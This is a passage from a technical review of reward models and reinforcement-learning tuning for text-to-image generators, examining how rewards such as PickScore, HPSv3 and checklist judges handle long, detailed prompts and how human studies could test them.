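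In their study of *ToPO*, Xu and colleagues had sixteen people compare pictures for 300 prompts without knowing which method had made them, judging faithfulness separately from appeal. They chose the tuned SDXL over the untuned one 67.3% of the time for faithfulness and 73.3% for appeal. Preference tuning can improve faithfulness as judged by people, though the gain in appeal was larger. The results don't distinguish between short and long prompts.

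### Do gains on simple prompts carry over to complex ones?

*Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 simple prompts about animals raised rewards on both those prompts and 500 "complex" prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The paper's examples of complex prompts include "A panda riding a motorcycle" and "Fantasy castle on a hilltop", so the experiment tests transfer from very short prompts to other short prompts.

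The evaluation also uses the same family of rewards that guided the tuning. On the animal prompts, each generator is scored by the reward it was tuned on, and the same appears to be true for the complex prompts. The table shows how much of each gain carried over. The last row uses the image's JPEG file size, which tuning can reduce, as the reward. That row comes from TailorPO, the team's basic method, and the others come from TailorPO-G, a variant that also uses the reward's gradient.

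| Reward | Gain on animal prompts | Gain on complex prompts | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.48 | 0.19 | 40% |
| ImageReward | 0.61 | 0.29 | 48% |
| Aesthetic score | 1.17 | 0.76 | 65% |
| HPSv2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 88% |
| Small file size | 98.80 | 91.63 | 93% |

Gains in the file-size reward, which ignores the prompt, carry over almost completely. A generator that learns to make flat, simple pictures of cats will make flat, simple pictures of castles too. The transfer of a reward is therefore not evidence that the generator follows complex prompts better. PickScore and ImageReward, which do use the prompt, kept less than half of their gains. An increase of 0.19 in PickScore corresponds to a 55% chance that the tuned generator's picture is preferred over the untuned generator's.

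Ren and colleagues ran a user study only on the animal prompts, and they asked about visual appeal and general preference. A checklist for the complex prompts would have tested the claim directly.

*PromptRL* offers some evidence against easy transfer from short prompts to long ones. Wang and colleagues tested tuned and untuned generators on original prompts and on a language model's rewrites of them.

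| Generator | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | PickScore, original prompts | PickScore, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, untuned | 0.58 | 0.63 | 22.30 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | 23.33 | 23.13 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | 23.63 | 23.21 |

Rewriting the prompts helped the untuned generator but hurt the two tuned ones. Flow-GRPO's lead over the untuned generator on GenEval shrank from 0.34 to 0.18, so about half of the improvement depended on the original wording. Its lead in PickScore shrank by only about a quarter, from 1.03 to 0.79. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuned generators learn superficial patterns in the training prompts. If so, switching from short prompts to dense captions could hurt them even more, because it changes length and content as well as wording.

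Some of the drop could also come from rewrites that damaged the request, as seems to have happened in *RePrompt*. If the rewrites made 12% of the prompts impossible to satisfy, scores of 0.92 and 0.88 would fall to the observed 0.81 and 0.77. The untuned generator would also lose points on those prompts, but it fails many more of the original prompts, so clearer wording could help it more. Checking the rewrites by hand would show how much of the drop this explains.

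The generator in Flow-GRPO was tuned on GenEval's own automatic check, so preference rewards did not cause its result on GenEval. The broader lesson for long prompts is that a generator can become dependent on the wording of its tuning prompts even when the reward measures the right thing.

### Reinforcement learning on short test prompts

Newer work on reinforcement learning has produced large gains, mostly on short prompts. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) follows DanceGRPO in tuning on 103,700 prompts from HPSv2's collection and testing on 400 more. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) compares gradient methods on 400 test prompts from the same collection and on GenEval. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO-family methods on GenEval, the accuracy of text rendered in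 images, and PickScore. Flow-GRPO scores 0.95, 0.92 and 23.31 respectively. It can optimise each of these rewards directly, so high scores show that the optimisation worked but not whether the images include the details of a paragraph-long prompt.

Several of these papers report overoptimisation on short prompts. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues found that tuning on HPSv2 oversaturated colours. UnifiedReward, a reward built on a vision-language model, made pictures unnaturally dark while the score kept rising. When *DiT-Reward* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on a new reward, that reward kept rising after the outside scores had peaked. UnifiedReward and DiT-Reward aren't CLIP models, so replacing CLIP doesn't by itself prevent overoptimisation.

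Overoptimisation doesn't always appear, however. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) tuned the generator FUDOKI on PickScore and raised its score from 20.87 to 23.00 "without evident reward hacking". Five other metrics improved on DrawBench, a separate set of test prompts, but three of them (ImageReward, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward) are also preference rewards, so they may share PickScore's errors. The GenEval score also rose during tuning, which is stronger evidence because GenEval checks specific objects and attributes. Ba and colleagues, by contrast, saw the GenEval average fall from 0.69 to 0.66 after PickScore tuning. Their generator started with a PickScore of 22.03, so it may have had less room for real improvement than FUDOKI.

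Tuning also reduces variety. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with GRPO. A measure of how much its pictures differ from one another fell from 0.647 to 0.376. Recall, roughly the share of the original generator's range that the tuned one still covers, fell from 1.00 to 0.07. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original generator raised recall only to 0.08, and their own method, DRIFT, raised it to 0.17. Tuning on HPSv2 had a similar effect. Long prompts already reduce variety, so if tuning reduces it further, generating more pictures will be even less likely to produce a detail that the first ones missed.

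Pref-GRPO's benchmark, UniGenBench, checks between one and five specific points for each of its 600 prompts. Wang and colleagues report an overall improvement of 5.84% with their method, which replaces absolute scores with the share of pairwise comparisons that an image wins. UniGenBench gives a more detailed check than a reward score, but a DOCCI description contains about ten times as many facts as the most demanding UniGenBench prompt.

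*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares PickScore with a reward for text match, using the same generator for both. A vision-language model answers whether the image matches the caption, and the reward is

100 × sigmoid(logit for yes − logit for no),

where the logits are the model's raw scores for the two answers, and the sigmoid turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Holding the generator fixed while changing the reward is the right way to find out what the reward does. The outside checks include OneIG-Bench, which has prompts of more than 60 words as well as short ones. Like the other checks, OneIG-Bench relies on automatic scores, so it can't show whether people would agree.

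### A study that would isolate the reward's effect

A direct test would have people compare images from a tuned generator and its untuned version on short, keyword and long prompts that describe the same scene. For the Chevrolet, the short prompt could be "an old blue Chevrolet parked in front of a barber shop". The keyword prompt could list the same items with "8k" and "highly detailed", and the long one could be the full DOCCI description. Both generators should start from the same noise to reduce chance differences between their images.

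A third generator should serve as a control, trained for the same number of steps on the same prompts but without the reward, for example on its own unselected pictures. This would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of additional training. In LongAlign, supervised training alone produced most of the gain in VQAScore.

People would then check each picture against a list of questions, as in DSG. Some questions would cover the facts that all three prompts share, such as the car and its colour, and others would cover the details found only in the long version, such as the brick and the scissors. With separate questions, raters do not have to keep a whole paragraph in mind, which the Imagen 3 team found too difficult for them. Raters should also say which picture they like better, because they could prefer a generator's pictures even if those pictures leave out more details.

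The important result is how much the effect of reward tuning differs between short prompts and dense captions. Suppose tuning raises the share of correct facts by 2 points on short prompts and lowers it by 6 points on dense captions, a difference of 8 points. An average over all prompts might show almost no effect, and a test on dense captions alone wouldn't show whether tuning had hurt the generator in general.

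Existing studies each cover part of this design, but none both compares tuned and untuned models on each type of prompt and has people check the details. LongAlign varied prompt length but used only automatic judges. Ba and colleagues used human judges and several rewards but did not directly compare PickScore tuning with no tuning. The *ToPO* study had people compare tuned and untuned pictures and judge faithfulness separately, but it used no reward model and didn't break down the results by prompt length.

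### How many comparisons it would take

Suppose people prefer the tuned generator 60% of the time on short prompts and 55% on long ones. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent comparisons needed for each prompt type is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.55, this is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530. Three prompt types would require about 4,600 comparisons. Smaller studies can detect only larger gaps:

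| Comparisons per prompt type | Smallest gap between two win rates that the study would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points |
| 300 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 1,530 | 5 points |

A study with 100 prompts of each type would thus probably miss a fall from 60% to 50%, even though such a fall would mean that tuning has no benefit on long prompts. Even the 300 prompts that Ba and colleagues used would be slightly too few to detect this fall reliably.

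Adding raters helps less than adding prompts, because people who look at the same two pictures tend to agree. If the correlation between their answers is 0.4, ten raters on each of 300 pairs give 3,000 answers but only as much information as about 650 independent comparisons (3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.4)).

Checklists need fewer prompts than win-or-loss comparisons because each picture gets a score. Suppose the difference in score between the tuned and untuned pictures has a standard deviation of 33 points for short prompts with three facts, and 15 points for dense captions, whose scores average over more facts. These are guesses, since nobody has published the figures for a tuned and untuned pair. Detecting a 5-point difference in the effect of tuning between short prompts and dense captions would then take 7.84 × (0.33² + 0.15²) / 0.05², or about 410 prompts of each type.

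Using fewer prompts means asking more questions about each one. With 49 questions for each of two pictures per caption, 410 dense captions would require about 40,000 answers, even with one rater per picture. A team could reduce that number by asking about ten randomly chosen details per caption, as long as they cover both the beginning and the end of the text.

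## Retraining or replacing the reward

Each attempt to repair an image reward model also tests an explanation of why it fails on long captions. If the only problem is short training prompts, retraining an old model on long ones should restore its agreement with people. Using a model that accepts more text should do the same if the only problem is the limit on text length.

### Old rewards with new data

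Yang and colleagues retrained PickScore, ImageReward and FGA-BLIP2 (an alignment metric based on the vision-language model BLIP-2) on the human alignment scores in LongT2IBench. The table gives their rank correlations with human scores before and after retraining, along with those of LongT2IExpert, the team's new evaluator.

| Model | 30–50 words | 50–70 | 70–90 | 90–110 | Over 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
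| PickScore | 0.437 → 0.387 | 0.368 → 0.530 | 0.313 → 0.393 | 0.352 → 0.419 | 0.153 → 0.250 |
| ImageReward | 0.283 → 0.538 | 0.270 → 0.546 | 0.181 → 0.384 | 0.187 → 0.399 | −0.023 → 0.167 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 0.414 → 0.570 | 0.308 → 0.514 | 0.193 → 0.371 | 0.160 → 0.327 | 0.130 → 0.126 |
| LongT2IExpert | 0.781 | 0.605 | 0.548 | 0.435 | 0.431 |

ImageReward improved the most, and its correlation almost doubled even on the shortest prompts. If retraining kept its 35-token limit, the model improved without receiving any more text. It probably improved because the new labels measure only faithfulness, whereas it was originally trained to predict overall preference.

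On prompts above 110 words, retraining raises the correlations of PickScore and ImageReward, but they remain low, and it doesn't help FGA-BLIP2 at all. The correlations of all three models still drop sharply between the last two bands, while that of LongT2IExpert, which can process the whole prompt, stays level. This is good evidence that the text limit matters on the longest prompts. At 90–110 words, however, the retrained PickScore (0.419) nearly matches LongT2IExpert (0.435), even though CLIP's limit cuts off a third or more of each prompt.

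A longer text limit isn't enough either. On prompts above 110 words, Q-Eval-Score reaches 0.422 without any training on LongT2IBench, while VQAScore reaches only 0.242, even though both can process the full text. VQAScore asks a single question about the entire prompt. For a paragraph with dozens of details, the correct answer is "no" for almost every picture, so the ranking depends on small differences in the probability of "yes". Q-Eval-Score was trained on human ratings of alignment, which gives it a scale for partial matches.

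### LongT2IExpert and labels for single elements

LongT2IExpert is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model with seven billion parameters. It first lists the entities in the prompt and judges whether each one matches the picture. It then judges the attributes and relations of the entities that match, and finally gives an overall score. Training combines two losses:

loss = interpretation loss + 10 × (predicted score − human score)²

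The interpretation loss measures how much the written judgements differ from the annotators' marks. The score comes from a small network attached to the model rather than from the model's written output, so it can take any value.

LongT2IExpert's correlation is 0.781 on the shortest prompts and 0.431 on the longest. By the conversion used earlier, it orders about 79% of pairs correctly on the shortest prompts and about 65% on the longest. Training on long prompts gave it a large lead on shorter prompts, but its correlation on the longest is not clearly better than Q-Eval-Score's, given a margin of error of roughly 0.1.

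Yang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the components. The average of the rank and linear correlations over all lengths is about 0.44 for both the retrained PickScore and the retrained ImageReward. The seven-billion-parameter model reaches 0.474 when it learns only from overall scores and 0.557 when it also learns from the marks for individual elements, so the more detailed labels added more than the larger model did. Without the step-by-step procedure, the result was 0.516.

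The model is much better at confirming that an element is present than at finding mistakes:

| Elements | Accuracy on matching elements | Accuracy on mismatched elements |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 80.2% | 36.5% |
| Attributes | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| Relations | 40.6% | 20.8% |
| All | 60.7% | 25.8% |

These figures aren't comparable to guesses on yes-or-no questions. Always answering "yes" to such questions would get every matching relation right, but GPT-4o gets only 10.0%, probably because the evaluation also requires a model to identify the same elements as the annotators. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on LongT2IExpert to detect which details a picture lacks. Its overall score can still be useful because some errors on individual elements cancel out.

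### Describing the picture before comparing

Wang and colleagues tried comparing the prompt with a written description of the picture instead of with the picture itself. For TIT-Score, a vision-language model describes the picture in 250 to 350 words without receiving the prompt. A text embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding, then turns the prompt and the description into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity. In a second version, a language model compares the two texts and gives a score.

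On LPG-Bench, the first version matches human judgments on 66.4% of pairs when Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the descriptions. The second version reaches at best 66.5%, using Qwen2.5-VL 32B for the descriptions and Gemini for the comparisons. This 0.1-point difference is far smaller than the chance variation of about 0.7 points calculated earlier. Both results are well above the best existing metric's 59.2%, but both versions still misjudge about a third of the pairs.

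Much like PickScore, TIT-Score compresses a 250-word prompt into a single vector and compares it by cosine similarity, but PickScore gets 49.4% on the same pairs. A single vector can therefore hold enough of a long prompt to be useful if the text encoder handles long text well. The image description matters too, but results are similar when models of very different quality write it. With descriptions from Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, TIT-Score reaches 64.1%. Halving the size of the embedding model lowers the best result only to 65.6%.

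The same experiment compared this method with asking each vision-language model for a numerical rating. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Model that receives the picture | Direct rating | Description, then embedding | Description, then Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.1% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.4% | 63.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 22.1% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 34.0% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
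| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 66.4% | 65.6% |

Wang and colleagues don't say how they counted cases where a model rated both pictures equally, but the low figures support the earlier guess that they counted them as errors. Otherwise, Qwen2.5-VL 32B would have chosen the wrong picture 95.9% of the time, and reversing its choices would give a far better metric than TIT-Score.

Giving half a point for each tie, as Kirstain and colleagues do, would change the results. A model that is right on a share c of the pairs could then score at most c + (1 − c)/2, if all its other answers were ties. For Qwen2.5-VL 32B this maximum is 52%, so its ratings are nearly useless under either rule. For MiMo-VL it is 67%, which is above its TIT-Score result. The experiment therefore shows that whole-number ratings are too coarse for many models, but it doesn't show that these models can't judge the pictures. Using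 the probabilities of all the possible ratings, instead of only the most likely rating, would avoid most ties.

TIT-Score has a different weakness. The describer isn't given the prompt, so it may leave out a requested detail, such as a small brick behind a car, even when the picture shows it. The prompts in LPG-Bench were about as long as the descriptions and full of style and mood, which suits the method. DOCCI captions contain more facts in half as many words, and nobody appears to have tested TIT-Score on them.

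### HPSv3: a larger model and newer pictures

The repairs described so far measure faithfulness. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 in August 2025 to predict overall preference, as the original reward models did, but they replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B and changed the data. HPSv3's prompts vary widely in length. One sample caption describes a peacock in about 140 words, slightly more than the average DOCCI description, while another prompt is just "garden full of golden flowers".

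HPSv3 also predicts how uncertain each score is. It represents each image's score as a normal distribution and, when comparing two images, averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both distributions. Greater uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%, which limits the effect of a wrong label. This raised pairwise accuracy on HPSv3's own test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

Most of the improvement depends on combining the new model with the new data, as the accuracies on that test set suggest:

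| Model | Trained on HPSv2's data | Trained on HPSv3's mix |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6% | 76.9% |

CLIP gains nothing from the new data, and the larger model gains little without it. Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller version with two billion parameters, also accepts long text but reaches only 66.3% on the new mix, so the larger model's advantage must come from more than a longer text limit. Much of the new training data comes from the same sources as the test pairs, so the 76.9% may partly reflect familiarity with those sources.

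These accuracies combine short and long prompts, and neither the HPSv3 paper nor the one on its successor breaks accuracy down by prompt length. The published averages therefore don't show whether HPSv3 leads because it is much better on paragraph-length prompts or only because it is better at judging modern images made from short ones.

Tuning a generator on a reward can raise its score while making its pictures follow the prompt less closely. Ma and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards and compared the pictures by eye. Tuning on HPSv2 tended to add accessories, light spots and objects that the prompt didn't mention, and tuning on HPSv3 did so less. But in their work on *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, using 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. After 1,000 steps, the HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, while the share of checklist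 questions that the pictures satisfied had fallen by about 14% of its starting value. HPSv3 doesn't have CLIP's text limit, so that limit can't explain the loss.

### HPSv3++ and changes in the generator

HPSv3++, from June 2026, addresses both the differences in strength between generators and the changes in each generator during tuning. It switches to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and to pictures from Qwen-Image. It uses a new collection of about 185,000 prompts, 69% of them in English. The English prompts have a median length of 32 words but a mean of 61, so a minority of long prompts raises the average. Many are captions of real photographs, and some ask for written text in the picture.

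People labelled text match and appearance separately, which removes one source of confusion in older preference data. Two automatic judges, Qwen3-VL-32B and HPSv3, then scored the same pairs, and any pair where both disagreed with the human label was discarded. This reduced the text-match pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. If the judges fail to detect details in long prompts, the filter would remove the very examples that could train a new model to detect them. The filter also makes the remaining test pairs easier for automatic models.

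Training has two stages. The first adds the new data without erasing what HPSv3 had learned. At each step, the program computes one gradient from new pairs (g) and one from old pairs (h). If they point in conflicting directions, it removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g · h / |h|²) h

The second stage also gives the model an estimate of the generator's strength, which a small network infers from the pictures, and a measure of how far tuning has progressed. These inputs adjust the part of the model that computes the score. Training on unlabelled pictures then pushes the scores within a group further apart, especially for strong generators and late in tuning.

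The motivation is that pictures become more alike during tuning. In one example, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of HPSv3++ rose from 1.23 to 2.67. A wider spread isn't useful unless HPSv3++ also orders the pictures better, because GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all differences by the same factor would leave the training signal unchanged.

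The new model was more accurate than HPSv3, scoring 86.7% against 76.9% on HPSv3's test set and 88.1% against 73.3% on the new test of text match. More than half of the gain on text match came from the second stage of training, which raised accuracy from 79.8% to 88.1%. This is surprising because that stage used labels for appearance only. It also trained the model to rank pictures from different generators, which may help on HPSv3's test set, where many pairs compare generators. But that can't explain the gain on text match, where both pictures come from Qwen-Image.

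HPSv3++ seems to be a safer tuning reward than HPSv3 on short prompts. After 500 steps of tuning on Pick-a-Pic prompts, FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score fell from 0.870 to 0.825 with HPSv3 but rose to 0.903 with HPSv3++. SDXL's score fell from 0.869 to 0.803 with HPSv3 and to 0.831 with HPSv3++. Twelve people compared pictures from two tuned versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts and chose the version tuned with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. They judged text match and quality together, and the study doesn't report results by prompt length.

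### Checklists as rewards

A checklist can replace the single judgement with many small ones. *RubricRL* (2025) has a language model write criteria for each prompt, such as object counts and spatial relations. The same model marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of these marks. Ban and colleagues add dependencies between questions, as in the DSG method.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues used such a checklist to tune FLUX.1-dev for 1,250 steps. The table gives relative changes on 1,000 other prompts from Arena.

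| Training reward | Checklist score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | −1.1% | rose |
| Checklist | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both, normalised separately | +10.5% | +3.5% |

Training on either reward alone slightly worsened the other's score, while training on both improved both. How the rewards are combined matters. Suppose four pictures have preference scores of 8, 9, 10 and 11 and satisfy 29, 28, 27 and 26 of 30 checklist questions. Adding the preference score to the checklist share (0.97 down to 0.87) gives totals of about 8.97, 9.93, 10.90 and 11.87. The least complete picture gets the highest total because preference scores vary much more than checklist shares. If each reward is first normalised within the group, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for preference and the same numbers in reverse for the checklist. They cancel, so training doesn't favour the attractive picture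 at the expense of the complete one.

This also addresses the dilution in the earlier toy calculation. One omission still lowers the checklist score by only 1/30, but its effect now depends on how that drop compares with the score differences among pictures from the same prompt.

Checklists usually cover only what should be present, so a generator could add clutter without losing points. In their October 2026 paper, Ban and colleagues therefore wrote 182,000 questions about requested content and another 26,000 about unwanted content for 10,000 prompts. They apply the questions about unwanted content only when a prompt calls for strict adherence. For example, someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may welcome flowers beside it, but someone who asks for a minimalist picture probably wouldn't.

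They also found that tuning FLUX.2-dev on preference alone kept raising the reward while quality levelled off and then declined. This happened both with PickScore and with their own much larger reward model. Some rewards encouraged garbled writing that nobody had requested, or photorealism in pictures that were supposed to be cartoons. Detectors for these known faults now act as a veto:

adjusted preference = z − v × max(z, 0)

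Here, z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture with a z of 1.2 scores 0, while a faulty picture with a z of −0.5 still scores −0.5. Avoiding the fault earns no bonus, so the generator can't gain points just by passing the detectors' checks. But the veto covers only faults that the developers have noticed.

With the full method, FLUX.2-dev's Arena rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, users would prefer the tuned version about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4's rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which implies a preference rate of about 53%, but that gain is close to the margin of error. The ratings come from real users' votes, so they are better evidence than automatic scores, but they measure general preference over prompts of all lengths. The method also averages several separately tuned versions of the generator,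 so the gain isn't due to the checklist alone.

Other designs reduce the need for a separate judge or a fixed list. In *LatentUM* (2026), the generator's own image-understanding component answers questions such as how many teddy bears are in the picture. The reward is based on the probability of the correct option instead of a yes or no, which makes it more fine-grained, but the component may share the generator's errors. *RubricRM* (2026) trains a model to write its own criteria for each prompt and then score the candidates. Its reinforcement learning stage improves the scoring but not the writing of criteria, so the scores would still miss any detail the criteria leave out.

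### Cost and new weaknesses

The fixes differ in what they require for each picture and in how a generator could exploit them. The last column is partly speculative because most of these rewards have rarely been used for tuning on long captions.

| Reward | Work per picture | Gradient tuning | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | One pass through a CLIP model | Yes | Omit details past the text limit |
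| HPSv3 and HPSv3++ | One pass through a model with 7–8 billion parameters | Possible, with much more memory | Add appeal at the cost of requested details |
| LongT2IExpert | Written judgement of each element, then a score | Difficult | Make mistakes that it rarely detects |
| TIT-Score | A description of about 300 words, then an embedding | No | Display the prompt's words in the picture |
| Checklist | Answers to all questions | Not with plain yes-or-no answers | Add clutter, or exploit the judge's errors |

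Rewards without gradients still work with reinforcement learning. A checklist also takes less compute than the number of questions suggests, because a language model writes the questions once, before training, and the judge can answer all of them in a single call. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, answering them together was slightly more accurate than answering them one by one. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller judge that developers can run themselves instead of paying for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

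The judge's mistakes are harder to avoid. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B as the judge for training, and it agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of questions. On a DOCCI description with 49 facts, that would mean about four wrong answers per picture. If the errors were independent, the difference between two pictures' totals would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 49 × 0.919 × 0.081), or 2.7 questions, so the totals would often fail to show that one picture was missing a single detail, such as a brick. Random errors average out over many training steps, but a generator can learn to exploit consistent ones.
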